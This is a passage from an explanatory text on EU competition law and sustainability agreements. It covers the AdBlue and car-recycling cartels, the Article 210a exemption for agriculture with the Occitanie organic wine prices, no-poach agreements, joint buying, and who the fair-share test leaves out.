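The fourth condition applies however large the benefits are. According to the European Commission, an agreement that covers a whole industry can still meet it if the firms keep competing vigorously on at least one important parameter, such as price or quality. All the washing machine makers can therefore withdraw their least efficient models together, as long as they still compete on price and innovation. Ending competition over one variant of a product also does not necessarily end competition in a market with many variants.

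Much depends on what the companies can still compete on after the agreement. Soap makers who agree on an ingredient can still undercut each other's prices, but drug makers who agreed on quality in a country where the state sets prices would have far less to compete on.

The Commission also accepts that firms may eliminate competition for a limited time, provided this does not affect how competition develops afterwards. In its example, competitors temporarily limit production of a variant with a non-sustainable ingredient while they introduce a substitute and tell customers about it. This requirement can be hard to meet. Agreements to cut capacity carry more risk than a short pause in production, because a demolished factory is harder to replace than an idle production line is to restart. Managers who meet every month for two years to limit production also learn about each other's businesses,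 which may weaken competition after the agreement ends.

### What competitors learn from each other

The soap makers have to agree on a date for dropping the old ingredient, but they do not need to know each other's costs, monthly sales or investment plans. Sharing such information can weaken competition even if nobody proposes a cartel. If one maker learns that its rival's costs will rise by 10 cents, it can raise its own price with some confidence that the rival will follow. With monthly sales figures, each maker can quickly see whether the other has started to undercut it. If they know each other's launch dates, neither has to hurry. A maker that knows its rival has no plans for a new factory can put off building its own.

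To stay within the soft safe harbour's limit on exchanging sensitive information, firms often appoint an independent trustee, such as an accountant, who collects each firm's figures and returns only a total or an average.

Averages do little to hide each firm's figures in a small group. If the trustee tells two soap makers that their average cost is €5, the maker with a cost of €4 knows that its rival's is €6. With three firms, each can work out the average of the other two. Old figures are usually safer to share than recent ones because they are less useful for predicting what a rival will do next.

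Open membership is a weaker safeguard against this kind of leak, because every new member also hears what the others say. Agendas and minutes help more, especially with a lawyer in the room, because they give people a reason to keep to the subject and allow a participant who hears something improper to have its objection recorded before leaving. These measures do little against firms that want to collude, since they can leave the improper discussion out of the minutes.

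### Carmakers agree not to do more than the law requires

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Selective catalytic reduction removes much of this pollution by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust more thoroughly but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, worked together on this technology in technical meetings known as the "circles of five" (Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*). On 25 June 2009 they agreed to use small AdBlue tanks that would last 10,000 kilometres, which for most makers meant 8 to 10 litres (European Commission, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r*, 2021, the Polish summary of its decision). Small tanks saved weight, fuel and space. But the companies knew that more AdBlue would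 let their cars clean exhaust better than the law required in some driving conditions, and they signalled to each other that they would not aim for this.

They also exchanged figures on tank size, range and average AdBlue consumption. A rival can combine tank size, a seemingly harmless technical detail, with range to estimate roughly how much exhaust cleaning to expect. For example, a car that uses 8 litres in 10,000 kilometres uses 0.8 litres per 1,000 kilometres.

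The Commission treated this as a restriction by object, although the case did not concern prices, costs or volumes. According to the law firm Leigh Day, it was the first EU cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development. The case was separate from the scandal over software that cheated emissions tests.

Daimler revealed the cartel in December 2015, 14 months after it ended, and paid no fine because it was the first to come forward. Volkswagen applied for leniency in July 2016, and the European Commission inspected the companies' premises in October 2017. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million, after a 45% reduction for its evidence, and BMW about €373 million. Both received 10% off for settling and 20% off because the Commission had not punished this kind of cartel before. The Commission's percentages imply that, even after these reductions, BMW's fine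 was about 72% of its 2013 sales of the diesel cars concerned.

It is uncertain how much pollution the cartel caused. The companies never adopted a uniform tank, and their tanks remained much larger than the sizes they had discussed. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* says the company fitted two tanks in most of its vehicles. But a large tank does not show that a car cleaned its exhaust as well as it could have. The Commission also did not have to prove any effect on emissions to find a restriction by object.

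Officials also listed the cooperation they saw no reason to pursue, in a letter to the companies, the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021). It included the following:

| What the carmakers did together | Why officials had no objection |
|---|---|
| Developed software for dosing AdBlue | Each maker adapted it to its own models |
| Concentrated joint work on liquid AdBlue systems | Each could still develop and sell other technologies |
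| Standardised the filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump |
| Set minimum quality requirements for parts | Each could demand more |
| Discussed a supply network for AdBlue | The cars needed one; the makers could share demand data only in anonymised, aggregated form |
| Prepared a common position on future emissions laws | They could try to influence legislation, but not coordinate their conduct in the market |

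The fair-share test alone could easily have missed the unlawful part. If the companies had claimed an exemption for the whole project, they could have set the benefits of the joint technology against the harm from the agreed limit, as the soap makers might do with their price clause. The limit might even have passed the test on its own. Suppose a smaller tank cut the price of a car by €50, while buyers valued the lost exhaust cleaning at only €20 because other people breathe most of the exhaust. Each buyer would gain €30, and the test would not count the harm to everyone else.

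The indispensability condition would have exposed the collusion. A carmaker that wants a smaller tank can fit one without asking its rivals, and needs their agreement only to make sure that none of them sells a cleaner car. The condition on residual competition would not have exposed it, because the carmakers still competed on price, engines and much else.

### Carmakers coordinate on recycling

The second case began with a 2000 EU directive that required car manufacturers to bear all or a significant part of the cost of letting owners hand in worthless old vehicles free of charge. According to Bird & Bird's *EU – How could this happen?*, the manufacturers' lawful joint lobbying on the directive turned into collusion.

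The cartel lasted from May 2002 to September 2017, and the carmakers' association, ACEA, organised meetings and contacts (Reuters' *VW, Stellantis and other carmakers hit with US$495mil EU cartel fine* (2025)). Sixteen manufacturers took part. They agreed to treat recycling as profitable enough in itself and not to pay the businesses that dismantled old cars. American Recycler reports that they called this the "Zero-Treatment-Cost" strategy and shared sensitive details of their individual contracts with dismantlers.

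The car manufacturers also agreed not to compete in advertising how much of a car could be recycled, and not to disclose the recycled materials in new cars. The Commission concluded that they did this to keep recycling from influencing which car people bought, and to reduce the pressure on manufacturers to do more than the law required (Chambers and Partners' *Cartels 2025* (2025)).

Mercedes-Benz, formerly Daimler, was again the first to come forward. It applied for leniency in September 2019, two years after the cartel had ended, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* (2025), and so avoided a fine of about €35 million. The Commission raided the companies in 2022. In April 2025 it fined the other 15 manufacturers and ACEA about €458 million in total, including €127.7 million for Volkswagen, according to newmobility.news' *€485 million EU fine for 15 car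 brands and ACEA for recycling* (2025). The UK authority imposed over £77 million in further fines for similar conduct.

A trustee could have kept the contract details confidential, but it could not have stopped the companies from agreeing to pay nothing or to stay silent. Open membership would also have made little difference, because most of the industry was already taking part.

The fair-share test has trouble with both parts of the cartel. Dismantlers supply a service to carmakers and are not their customers. If carmakers saved €40 on each old car and passed half of it on to buyers of new cars, those buyers would gain €20 while dismantlers lost €40. Whether the test would catch this depends on whether an authority looks at car buyers or only at the market for dismantling. The indispensability condition gives a clearer answer. A carmaker that thinks dismantling pays for itself can refuse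 to pay on its own, but the agreement meant that a dismantler it refused could no longer look for a better offer from another carmaker.

The manufacturers' agreement not to advertise recycled materials would also have distorted the evidence for the fair-share test. A survey might have found that buyers would pay almost nothing extra for these materials, partly because they were not advertised. An authority that relied on that result without accounting for this would have estimated the harm from the agreement as close to zero.

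The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1738* (2026), adopted in July, repeals the old directive. Three years after the rules enter into force, manufacturers will have to pay for collecting and treating old vehicles, according to the European Parliament's *Circular economy*. They will presumably still negotiate the amount with dismantlers, so details of a rival's contracts will be as useful to them as before.

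## What happens when the fair-share test is dropped?

The indispensability test can expose collusion that the fair-share test misses, and EU law now relies on it almost entirely in agriculture. Article 210a of Regulation 1308/2013, the EU's main regulation on agricultural markets, allows farmers and the firms they deal with to restrict competition, even by agreeing on prices, if this is necessary to reach a sustainability standard higher than the law requires. They do not have to give consumers a fair share of the benefits. The EU added the article in December 2021. Clark Hill's *French wine sustainability agreement approved* (2025), a law firm's briefing, calls it significantly more permissive than the general exceptions.

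A regulation cannot normally remove a condition set by the Treaty. Agriculture is different because, under Article 42 of the Treaty, the competition rules apply to farm products only to the extent that the Parliament and the Council decide. They used this power to exclude qualifying agreements from Article 101(1), so these agreements do not have to meet the four conditions of Article 101(3).

### Which agreements qualify

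At least one party to the agreement must produce agricultural products. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *New EU Antitrust Regime for Agricultural Cooperation* (2023), the producer may make the agreement with other producers or with firms elsewhere in the food supply chain, including wholesalers and retailers. Two supermarkets therefore cannot use the article to agree on a price for organic milk by themselves, but they can join an agreement with dairy farmers. The Treaty's rules on agriculture exist largely to help farmers, so it would make little sense to let supermarkets rely on those rules without a farmer involved. However, a farmer may sign an agreement without having had much say in its terms.

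The agreement must also pursue an objective on a fixed list. The original list covered the environment, lower pesticide use, a lower risk of antimicrobial resistance, and animal health and welfare, but not better pay for farm workers.

The parties must apply a standard that goes beyond EU and national law. If the law allows 21 chickens per square metre, for example, farmers can use the article to agree on 19 but not on 21.

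Finally, every restriction must be indispensable to that standard. The European Commission's guidelines, *Lignes directrices de la Commission sur l'exclusion de l'article 101 du TFUE* (2023), divide this assessment into steps. According to Europe.bg's report on the draft guidelines, the parties must choose the option that restricts competition least, and the test also covers the amount of any agreed price and how long the restriction lasts.

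### Why consumers' share is missing

When the Parliament and the Council amended the article in 2026, they again reasoned, in a recital to the European Parliament's *Strengthening of the position of farmers in the food supply chain* (2026), that cooperation on stricter requirements can help to ensure "a fair standard of living for the agricultural community" and promote sustainable development.

The fair-share test would work against the first of these aims, raising farmers' incomes, because it gives those incomes no weight. If an agreement raises the price of milk by €1,000 in total, the test counts the €1,000 that buyers lose but not the €1,000 that farmers gain. The test would also block many agreements with purely environmental aims, because the people who benefit, such as a farm's neighbours, are often not its customers.

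Consumers keep some protection. The aims of the common agricultural policy in Article 39 of the Treaty include reasonable consumer prices, alongside farmers' standard of living. Under Article 210a(7), an authority may intervene if an agreement undermines those aims or risks excluding competition from the market, according to *Sustainability agreements in agriculture under Article 210a(7) of EU Regulation 1308/2013*, a notice by the Italian competition authority (AGCM). But it can intervene only after the parties have concluded the agreement, and a price can be reasonable even if buyers get nothing in return for paying more.

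| | Article 101(3) | Article 210a |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any firms | Parties that include an agricultural producer |
| Benefit | Any verifiable improvement or progress | A standard above the legal one, for a listed objective |
| Restrictions | Indispensable | Indispensable |
| Consumers | Must at least break even | No such condition, but an authority may act later if prices become unreasonable |
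| Remaining competition | The firms must prove that enough remains | An authority may act later if competition is at risk |

### Opinions in advance and intervention afterwards

Farmers judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions and do not have to notify anyone, as the European Commission confirms in a 2026 report on competition rules in agriculture. Since the guidelines came out on 8 December 2023, producers have also been able to ask the Commission for an opinion. The Commission has four months from a complete request to give one.

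If the Commission later finds that an agreement protected by an opinion no longer meets the conditions, it must declare that Article 101(1) applies to the agreement from then on, but not before. This protects farmers who relied on the opinion in good faith. The Commission may also change an opinion, particularly if the applicants gave it inaccurate information.

### Organic wine from Occitanie

The first opinion concerned wine from Occitanie, in southern France. VCF, which represents French cooperative wineries, proposed that growers and merchants agree each year on "orientation prices" for wine they trade in bulk. The proposal covered organic wine and wine with the HVE (Haute Valeur Environnementale) certificate, a French label for farms with high environmental standards.

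French growers had too much wine to sell. INAO's *Accord dans la filière vin pour les vins bio et HVE* (2026), a set of slides on the website of France's institute for quality labels, mentions a programme to pull up 27,000 hectares of vines in the winter of 2024–25. VCF worried that growers who could not recover the extra cost of sustainable methods would abandon those methods.

VCF began designing the agreement and talking to the Commission in January 2024, and filed its request on 21 March 2025. The Commission gave a favourable opinion on 15 July and published it two weeks later. The agreement covers six grape varieties for the 2025 and 2026 harvests.

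According to Jones Day's *EU Commission Approves French Winemakers' Sustainable Cooperation Agreement under Antitrust Exemption*, the Commission concluded that the agreement contained only restrictions strictly necessary for the higher standards. The agreement responds to the problem that shoppers had become more sensitive to price and did not know what sustainable wine costs to make. A grower who alone asks a merchant for a higher price can easily lose the sale to a neighbour, while a published price gives every grower the same starting figure. The parties also limited the restriction by making the prices non-binding, applying them only to bulk wine, and capping them at 20% above the cost of production.

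Inter Oc, the trade body for growers and merchants of Pays d'Oc wine, put the agreement into practice. An independent accounting firm estimated the costs. For organic wine, the calculation amounts to this:

c = G/y + V, with c ≤ p ≤ 1.2c

Here c is the cost of a hectolitre (100 litres) of wine, G is the cost of growing grapes on one hectare, y is the yield in hectolitres per hectare, V is the cost of turning grapes into a hectolitre of wine, and p is the orientation price. For white wine, G is €8,500 and V is €27. At a yield of 55 hectolitres per hectare, a hectolitre therefore costs about €155 + €27 = €182, and the parties may set a price of up to €218.

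Growers and merchants negotiated the prices in two separate groups, one for organic wine and one for HVE, so that neither group could discuss the other's product. Inter Oc's *Une première dans le secteur viticole* (2025) gives the results in euros per hectolitre. The organic figures here are for a yield of 55 hectolitres.

| Grape | Organic cost | Organic price | Margin | HVE cost | HVE price range |
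|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlot | 156 | 164 | 5% | 89 | 89–94 |
| Cabernet-Sauvignon | 156 | 179 | 15% | 93 | 93–98 |
| Chardonnay | 182 | 218 | 20% | 114 | 114–130 |
| Sauvignon | 182 | 209 | 15% | 104 | 104–115 |
| Grenache | 156 | 172 | 10% | 88 | 88–95 |
| Cinsault | 156 | 164 | 5% | 88 | 88–90 |

Only Chardonnay reaches the ceiling. Its margin is €36 a hectolitre, or 27 cents a bottle, compared with about 6 cents a bottle for Merlot.

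### Have the prices had any effect?

Buyers have largely been able to ignore at least one of the orientation prices. Inter Oc's *Accords de Durabilité* (2026) compares actual prices on 15 May 2026 with the orientation prices for the highest yields. One organic wine, which must be Cabernet-Sauvignon, had an orientation price of €147 a hectolitre, and all of it sold for less. Some of its growers may still have covered their costs, which were €128 a hectolitre at that yield. Vinetur's *Pays d'Oc Sets Bulk Wine Price Guidelines Up to €185 Per Hectoliter* (2025) reports that some growers doubted from the start that the prices would help.

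The agreement's results so far are weak, but it is too early to call it a failure, because the price of Cabernet-Sauvignon might have been even lower without it. The orientation prices can keep growers in organic farming only by raising what growers receive, which means someone pays more for wine. If they don't raise it, the restriction achieves nothing and is hard to describe as indispensable.

A second group followed in December 2025, when Inter Rhône, the trade body for Rhône valley wines, announced a reference price of €170 a hectolitre for organic Côtes-du-Rhône red and €130 for HVE. Vinetur's *Rhône Valley Sets €200 Per Hectoliter Reference Price for Organic Wines* (2025) reports that organic red was then selling in bulk for €129 on average, compared with €149 for conventional red. The Commission had not yet approved this agreement, and in late June 2026 its list of competition texts,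 *Agricultural, forestry and rural areas*, still included only the Occitanie opinion.

### What limits the price now

The 20% ceiling limits how far a price may exceed cost but not how far it may exceed the market price, and the Rhône figures show why this is a weakness. Moving organic red from €129 to €170 would raise its price by 32%, or about 31 cents a bottle. If €170 respects a ceiling like the one in Occitanie, the wine must cost at least €142 to make, so growers selling at €129 have been making a loss. Because such a ceiling is tied to cost, it allows a larger price rise when the market price is lower.

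Strict indispensability would produce a different limit, based on what a grower could earn by giving up organic methods. Suppose a grower makes 55 hectolitres of organic Merlot per hectare at a cost of €156 per hectolitre, and could earn a profit of €200 per hectare from conventional wine. A price of about €160 per hectolitre would match that profit and keep the grower organic. The ceiling of cost plus 20% would allow €187. The extra €27 would help a struggling grower, but it would not be necessary to preserve the organic vineyard.

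Bargaining has so far kept most prices well below the ceiling. Merchants have to pay these prices, and INAO reports that each group needed three or four meetings because the two sides found it hard to agree. But bargaining is a weaker restraint than this suggests, because if the merchants refuse, the growers may fall back on an agreement among themselves, subject to the same ceiling. Merchants also have less reason to resist a price that their rivals will pay too, since they can all try to pass it on to shops and drinkers.

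Competition from other wine is probably the stronger restraint. Organic wine makes up about 180,000 of the 6 million hectolitres of Pays d'Oc produced each year, or 3%, and merchants who find it too expensive can buy other wine. Farmers who supplied most of a staple food would not face this restraint. Slaughter and May's *EC issues first opinion on the compatibility of a sustainability agreement* raises this concern, asking how authorities will balance sustainability against the need to protect consumers from higher prices for essential foods.

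### The same wine under Article 101(3)

Without Article 210a, the wine agreement would probably have restricted competition by object, because it involved competing growers publishing a common price, even though nobody had to charge it.

The growers would then have had to prove all four conditions. Suppose the agreement covers 110,000 hectolitres of organic wine a year and raises the price by €20 per hectolitre, so buyers pay €2.2 million more a year. Suppose also that a quarter of this wine comes from growers who would otherwise have gone back to conventional methods. At a yield of 55 hectolitres per hectare, the agreement keeps 500 hectares organic. Buyers would therefore need to receive benefits worth at least €4,400 a year for each of those hectares.

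The agreement would almost certainly fail the fair-share test, because it is hard to see where such benefits would come from. Most buyers would get the same organic wine as before at a higher price. They might value knowing that the other vineyards stayed organic, but prices in the Rhône, where organic wine sells for less than conventional, do not suggest that they would pay much for it. The cleaner soil and water would benefit people in Occitanie, but many Pays d'Oc drinkers live elsewhere, since it is the leading French wine export by volume.

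Article 210a does not require this calculation. If only 5% of the wine came from growers about to give up organic methods, the agreement would keep 100 hectares organic at a cost to buyers of €22,000 per hectare. It could still qualify if the parties showed that no less restrictive measure would keep those growers organic. The indispensability test rules out charging buyers more than is necessary to obtain a benefit, but it does not require the benefit to be worth what they pay.

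The Dutch "Chicken of Tomorrow" plan might also have had a different outcome. It included poultry producers, aimed at animal welfare, and would have set a higher standard for regular chicken. Under Article 210a, it would not have mattered that shoppers valued the improvements at less than they cost. The case would have depended on whether supermarkets needed to withdraw all regular chicken together. They turned out not to, but nobody could be sure of this in 2015. With the fair-share test, the Dutch authority could reject the plan without correctly predicting what supermarkets would do on their own.

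### New social objectives

Regulation 2026/1739 has since widened the article by adding three objectives: supporting the economic viability of small family farms, attracting and supporting young producers, and improving working and safety conditions. It entered into force on 18 August 2026, according to CSQA's *Agri-food supply chain* (2026). Producers can request opinions on agreements with these objectives only from August 2028 and must rely on their own judgement until then.

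The first new objective makes the indispensability test much harder to apply. An authority can compare a price rise for organic wine with the number of hectares that stay organic. But if dairy farmers and cheesemakers agree on a higher milk price to keep small farms viable, the higher price is both the restriction and the means of achieving the benefit. The parties still need a standard stricter than the law, though it is unclear what such a standard would be for a farm's income. An authority could also ask how much money the farms need to survive, and whether the agreement gives that money only to small farms. Under the fair-share test, an agreement that only moved money from buyers to farmers would always fail.

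## Who can lose without the test noticing?

The fair-share test excludes the incomes of workers and other suppliers, as it does those of farmers. Suppose the soap makers' switch to a clean ingredient leaves soap buyers €10 million better off, even after a price rise. The old ingredient came from a single factory, which now closes, and its owners and workers lose €15 million. The agreement passes the test, although the buyers, owners and workers together are €5 million worse off.

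Only customers count as consumers, so a worker at a soap factory that closes is considered only if she also buys soap. An agreement can also pass the test while leaving some buyers worse off, because the test is applied to buyers as a group.

### Employers who agree not to compete for staff

Some agreements target workers directly. Suppose a worker is worth €24 an hour to each of several warehouses. Competition for staff pushes the wage up to €24, and 2,000 people take jobs. If the warehouses agree to pay only €14, perhaps 1,000 people still want to work there. Those who stay lose €10 an hour each, or €10,000 an hour in total, which the warehouses gain. The 1,000 who leave would have worked for between €14 and €24, say €19 on average, so they lose about €5 an hour each, or €5,000 an hour in total, which nobody gains. The detergent cartel causes the same kinds of loss, except that its members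 are sellers and the warehouses are buyers.

Lower wages usually do not benefit the warehouses' customers. *Antitrust in Labour Markets* (Aresu, Erharter and Renner-Loquenz, 2024), a policy brief by Commission staff writing in their own name, explains that employers who hold wages down this way hire fewer people, so they produce less and prices tend to rise.

In a no-poach agreement, employers promise not to hire or approach each other's staff. The agreement doesn't set wages, but a software engineer, for example, loses outside offers she could have used to ask for a raise. Such agreements are usually secret, so she cannot demand higher pay in return when she takes the job. In *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), the judgment on Portuguese football clubs, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated no-poach agreements as equivalent to sharing sources of supply, which the Treaty lists as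 an example of a restriction of competition. But the Court also told the Portuguese judges to consider the pandemic, so it was somewhat more cautious than Aresu and colleagues, who had thought a brief look at the context would usually be enough.

The Commission first punished a no-poach agreement in June 2025, when it fined the food delivery company Delivery Hero €223.3 million and its rival Glovo €105.7 million, according to Agence Europe's *Fines totalling €329 million imposed on Delivery Hero and Glovo*. Delivery Hero had used a stake in Glovo to limit competition between them (Fortune's *EU fines Delivery Hero and Glovo $376 million* (2025)). From July 2018 to July 2022, the companies agreed not to poach each other's employees, exchanged sensitive information and divided up national markets. The law firm Reed Smith (2025) reports that the Commission opened the case itself, using information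 from national authorities and its own whistleblowing tool. Such investigations matter because employees can hardly complain about an agreement they don't know about. The fines cover all three practices, so they do not show how severely the Commission would punish a no-poach agreement alone.

Aresu and colleagues think such agreements are unlikely to qualify for an exemption. Employers can ask staff to stay for a minimum period or repay a reasonable part of the training costs, which weakens the argument that they will not train people whom a rival can hire away. Workers who cannot move also have less reason to improve their skills.

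Employers could not easily defend lower pay by pointing to lower prices either. Under the Commission's general guidelines on Article 101(3), savings from the mere exercise of market power do not count, and benefits generally count only in the market where the harm occurs. A wage-fixing agreement that cost workers €15 million would therefore probably fail even if buyers gained €10 million. The soap makers' agreement can pass because it did not restrict competition for the factory's workers, who lost their jobs as a side effect.

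A sustainability agreement may contain a no-poach clause. If the soap makers run a joint laboratory, for example, each may worry about losing its best chemists to the other. According to Aresu and colleagues, the clause can escape Article 101(1) as part of a lawful project only if the project would be impossible without it, not just harder or less profitable. The clause would also have to cover only the staff the project needs, and only for a justifiable period.

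### Supermarkets that buy together

Suppose several supermarkets jointly negotiate a discount of 10 cents a litre on 150 million litres of milk. The dairies lose €15 million. The supermarkets keep €5 million and pass the other €10 million on to shoppers.

Whether this is lawful depends partly on how the buyers negotiate. In one of the European Commission's examples, five recycling companies buy used phones and extract gold, silver and copper from them, as a more sustainable alternative to mining. They negotiate separately with the small businesses that collect the phones, but agree among themselves, secretly or openly, on a maximum price. This is a buyer cartel and restricts competition by object, although the five buy only 12% of the phones. If they negotiated openly as a group, this would probably be lawful, provided they also made no more than 15% of sales in the market where they sell.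 The collectors might get the same lower price either way, but they could at least look for a better offer, since other companies buy 88% of the phones.

When joint buyers have more market power, the Commission also worries that suppliers with little bargaining power may invest less or reduce the quality or range of their products. A dairy that earns less but keeps producing the same milk is harder to fit into this analysis. In another example, five steelmakers with 40% of purchases obtain a 20% discount on iron ore. The Commission asks whether their cooperation will lead to collusion on steel, and treats their failure to lower steel prices as a possible sign of it. It does not discuss what the ore supplier loses.

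The Commission's guidance on exempting joint buying could be read to count harm to suppliers. The buyers must pass savings on to consumers "to an extent that outweighs any restrictive effects on competition". If "any" includes effects on dairies, the shoppers' €10 million gain might have to outweigh some of the dairies' €15 million loss. But the Commission never says that suppliers need compensation, and it requires only that savings reach the buyers' customers.

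The Commission also lists lower purchase prices among the benefits of joint buying, which seems to conflict with its general rule that savings from market power do not count. One way to reconcile them is to ask where the discount comes from. Suppose supermarkets that buy milk together get a discount of 10 cents a litre. If larger orders save the dairies 2 cents a litre in transport, that is a real saving, and the supermarkets could claim it as a benefit. The other 8 cents would only be a transfer from dairies to supermarkets and shoppers.

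### Standards that small firms cannot afford

A sustainability standard can also push out small competitors. Suppose every soap maker that wants a new label must pay €50,000 a year for an audit. A company that sells 50 million bars pays 0.1 cents a bar, while one that sells 200,000 bars pays 25 cents. If both make a profit of 20 cents a bar before the audit fee, the small company cannot afford the label.

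The small company can still sell soap without the label, but this helps little if supermarkets stop stocking unlabelled soap. The European Commission recognises that standards can be expensive to follow and can exclude competitors, so its soft safe harbour requires "effective and non-discriminatory access". A flat fee of €50,000 is the same for everyone, so the small company would have to argue that its access is not effective. Charging by the bar would solve the problem, because about 0.2 cents a bar would pay for both audits. A standard that sets only a goal, such as less pollution per bar, also helps because each firm can choose the cheapest way to reach it.

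If the small company closes anyway, its owner's loss does not count in the fair-share test. Its customers' loss does, but it may be small. If they have to buy soap that is worth 10 cents less to them, they lose €20,000 a year in total. The loss could grow if the remaining makers later use their stronger position to raise prices, but an authority would find this hard to predict.

Competition law generally accepts that efficient firms drive others out of business. That principle is a weaker justification here, because the small company may be just as good at making soap as its large rival. It fails because it has to spread a cost that its competitors agreed on over fewer bars.

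### Buyers who lose while others gain

Some buyers, especially poorer ones, can also lose even when the average buyer gains. In the washing machine example, a household that paid €60 more and saved €15 a year for five years came out €7 ahead at a discount rate of 4%. If the same household has to borrow the €60 at 30%, its savings are worth only about €37 today, and it loses €23. People who pay such rates are often those with the least money.

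Willingness to pay creates a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 shoppers each buy a kilo of chicken a week, and an agreement on animal welfare raises the price by €1.40. If 300 of them would pay €5 more for the improvement and the other 700 would pay nothing, the total weekly benefit is €1,500 and the total weekly cost is €1,400. The agreement passes the test, but the 700 together pay €980 a week for an improvement they would not have bought. Some of the 700 may care about chickens as much as the other 300 do but be unable to afford to pay more.

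A survey can easily include a question about income, and firms could then show how gains and losses differ between richer and poorer buyers. This would not change the result of the test, but it would let an authority see who loses and ask whether the firms could keep a cheaper product on sale.

### Higher wages for workers abroad

The test can also block an agreement that helps workers more than it harms buyers. The European Commission gives the hypothetical example of a campaign that persuades most clothing companies in the EU to buy only from producers in developing countries that pay certain minimum wages. The companies agree not to sell other clothing, and 85% of clothing sold in the EU now carries the campaign's label. Textile workers' wages rise by 20% on average.

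Clothing prices hardly change. Wages make up about 30% of the local cost of producing a cotton shirt, so the raise adds at most 6% to the factory price. Companies in the EU add a margin of 200–300% to that price, so their prices need to rise by at most 1.5–2%. The workers may also become more productive because they can afford better food and healthcare. Estimates of the actual effect on prices range from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 0.8% and are not statistically different from zero. The Commission concludes that the agreement is unlikely to harm customers appreciably and so falls outside Article 101(1).

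It therefore needs no estimate of what higher wages are worth. The food and healthcare matter in its analysis only because they may make clothing cheaper. The conclusion also depends heavily on the price estimates, which do not rule out a small increase. If Europeans spent €100 billion a year on the companies' clothing, a 0.8% price rise would cost them €800 million.

Suppose instead that the wage increase did raise prices appreciably, adding 30 cents to both the €5 factory price of a shirt and its €20 retail price. On 10 million shirts, workers gain €3 million and buyers pay €3 million more. The buyers live far from the workers, so the wage gain counts only to the extent that buyers value it. If they would pay an average of 20 cents a shirt for it, they receive €2 million of non-use value and are still €1 million worse off. The agreement fails the fair-share test, although the workers gain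 three times the buyers' net loss.

### Do other laws fill the gap?

Other rules do protect some of these groups. The Court of Justice points out in the football case that Article 101(1) covers agreements about anything firms need for production, including labour. The article is therefore a strong defence against wage fixing, no-poach agreements and buyer cartels.

The factory that made the old soap ingredient gets much less protection. The European Commission says that agreements between buyers to avoid certain suppliers because of their products, production processes or working conditions do not generally restrict competition by object. An authority would have to find harm to competition, and the factory's lost sales alone would not be enough.

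This is partly fair, since suppliers have no right to keep their customers, and the factory would have had no claim if both soap makers had switched independently. But without the agreement, one maker might have kept buying for another year or two, giving the factory time to find new customers or develop a new product.

Article 102 of the Treaty forbids dominant firms from abusing their position, for instance by imposing unfair purchase prices. This could help a supplier that depends on one very powerful buyer, but supermarkets with 15% of the market each are unlikely to be dominant individually and are hard to prove dominant together. A directive also protects food suppliers against unfair trading practices, and some national laws protect businesses that depend economically on a trading partner. These rules can stop a supermarket from treating a dairy badly, but they do not generally guarantee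 the dairy a good price.

Labour law sets minimum wages and requires notice before dismissal. It gives little protection to the software engineer, whose salary is probably well above the minimum and who loses only a raise she might have received. It also doesn't guarantee the textile workers a higher wage, since they work in other countries.

### Counting workers and suppliers

A wider test would add suppliers' and workers' gains and losses to those of buyers. It could also count the profits of the firms in the agreement. The choice of test changes the result in all three earlier examples. The table gives amounts in millions of euros and assumes that the soap and clothing companies' profits do not change.

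| Agreement | Buyers | Suppliers or workers | Firms | Buyers only | Buyers, suppliers and workers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner soap | +10 | −15 | 0 | Passes | Fails (−5) | Fails (−5) |
| Cheaper milk | +10 | −15 | +5 | Passes | Fails (−5) | Passes (0) |
| Higher textile wages | −1 | +3 | 0 | Fails | Passes (+2) | Passes (+2) |

If the test counted the firms' profits, cartels could pass it very easily. The detergent cartel cost customers €1,800 a week and earned the firms €1,600, so a cost saving of €200 a week would be enough to justify it. It is safer to add suppliers and workers but leave out the firms themselves.

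This still leaves the question of how much each group should count. An extra euro probably matters more to a textile worker than to a European shopper. If B is the gain to buyers, W the gain to workers or suppliers, and k the weight given to W, an agreement would pass when

B + kW ≥ 0

The soap agreement passes if k is at most about 0.67, and the textile agreement passes if k is at least about 0.33. An authority that chose 0.5 would allow both, while one that chose 1 would allow only the textile agreement. The Treaty does not set a value for k, so two authorities could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence.

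A simpler rule would require every group to break even separately. That would protect the factory's workers and the dairies without weights. But it would also block the textile agreement, because buyers lose €1 million, and make harmful products very hard to phase out, since someone nearly always earns a living from making them.

Galli and Santoni (2026), in *Green Rules, Fragmented Fields*, describe a broader debate about whether consumer welfare should come before other social goals. They think the EU treaties allow some room for sustainability in competition law, but that using it makes the law less predictable. They cite a review by Iacovides and Stylianou (2024) of more than 4,000 decisions, opinions and speeches from 1960 to 2022. Where sustainability was relevant, the Commission endorsed it as a goal of competition law in 83% of its decisions, but the EU courts did so in only 29% of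 theirs. It is therefore uncertain whether the courts would accept a new reading of "consumers" that included workers. The word itself is also an obstacle, because it appears in the Treaty.

Supporters of a wider test can reply that the present one is not very precise either, since firms already have to put a price on cleaner air and choose a discount rate. But these estimates all concern the same group of people, so firms at least know whose gains and losses to measure. With a wider test, they would also have to estimate how soon the factory's workers could find new jobs and what those jobs would pay.

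Galli and Santoni conclude that competition law can support sustainability but cannot replace specific regulation. The same division of labour would make sense for the soap factory, since a government can pay for retraining or require decent redundancy pay without deciding how many euros of cheaper soap are worth one euro of lost wages.

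## What have crisis cartels and emergency exemptions shown?

In a crisis cartel, competitors in a depressed industry agree to cut capacity or output. Closures are therefore the purpose of the agreement, not a side effect like the factory closure in the soap makers' agreement. The European Commission approved a few crisis cartels in the 1980s and 1990s, but they have had little chance of approval since the Court of Justice ruled on one in the Irish beef industry in 2008. During the COVID-19 pandemic, authorities again tolerated emergency cooperation, this time mostly to relieve shortages.

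### The argument for closing plants together

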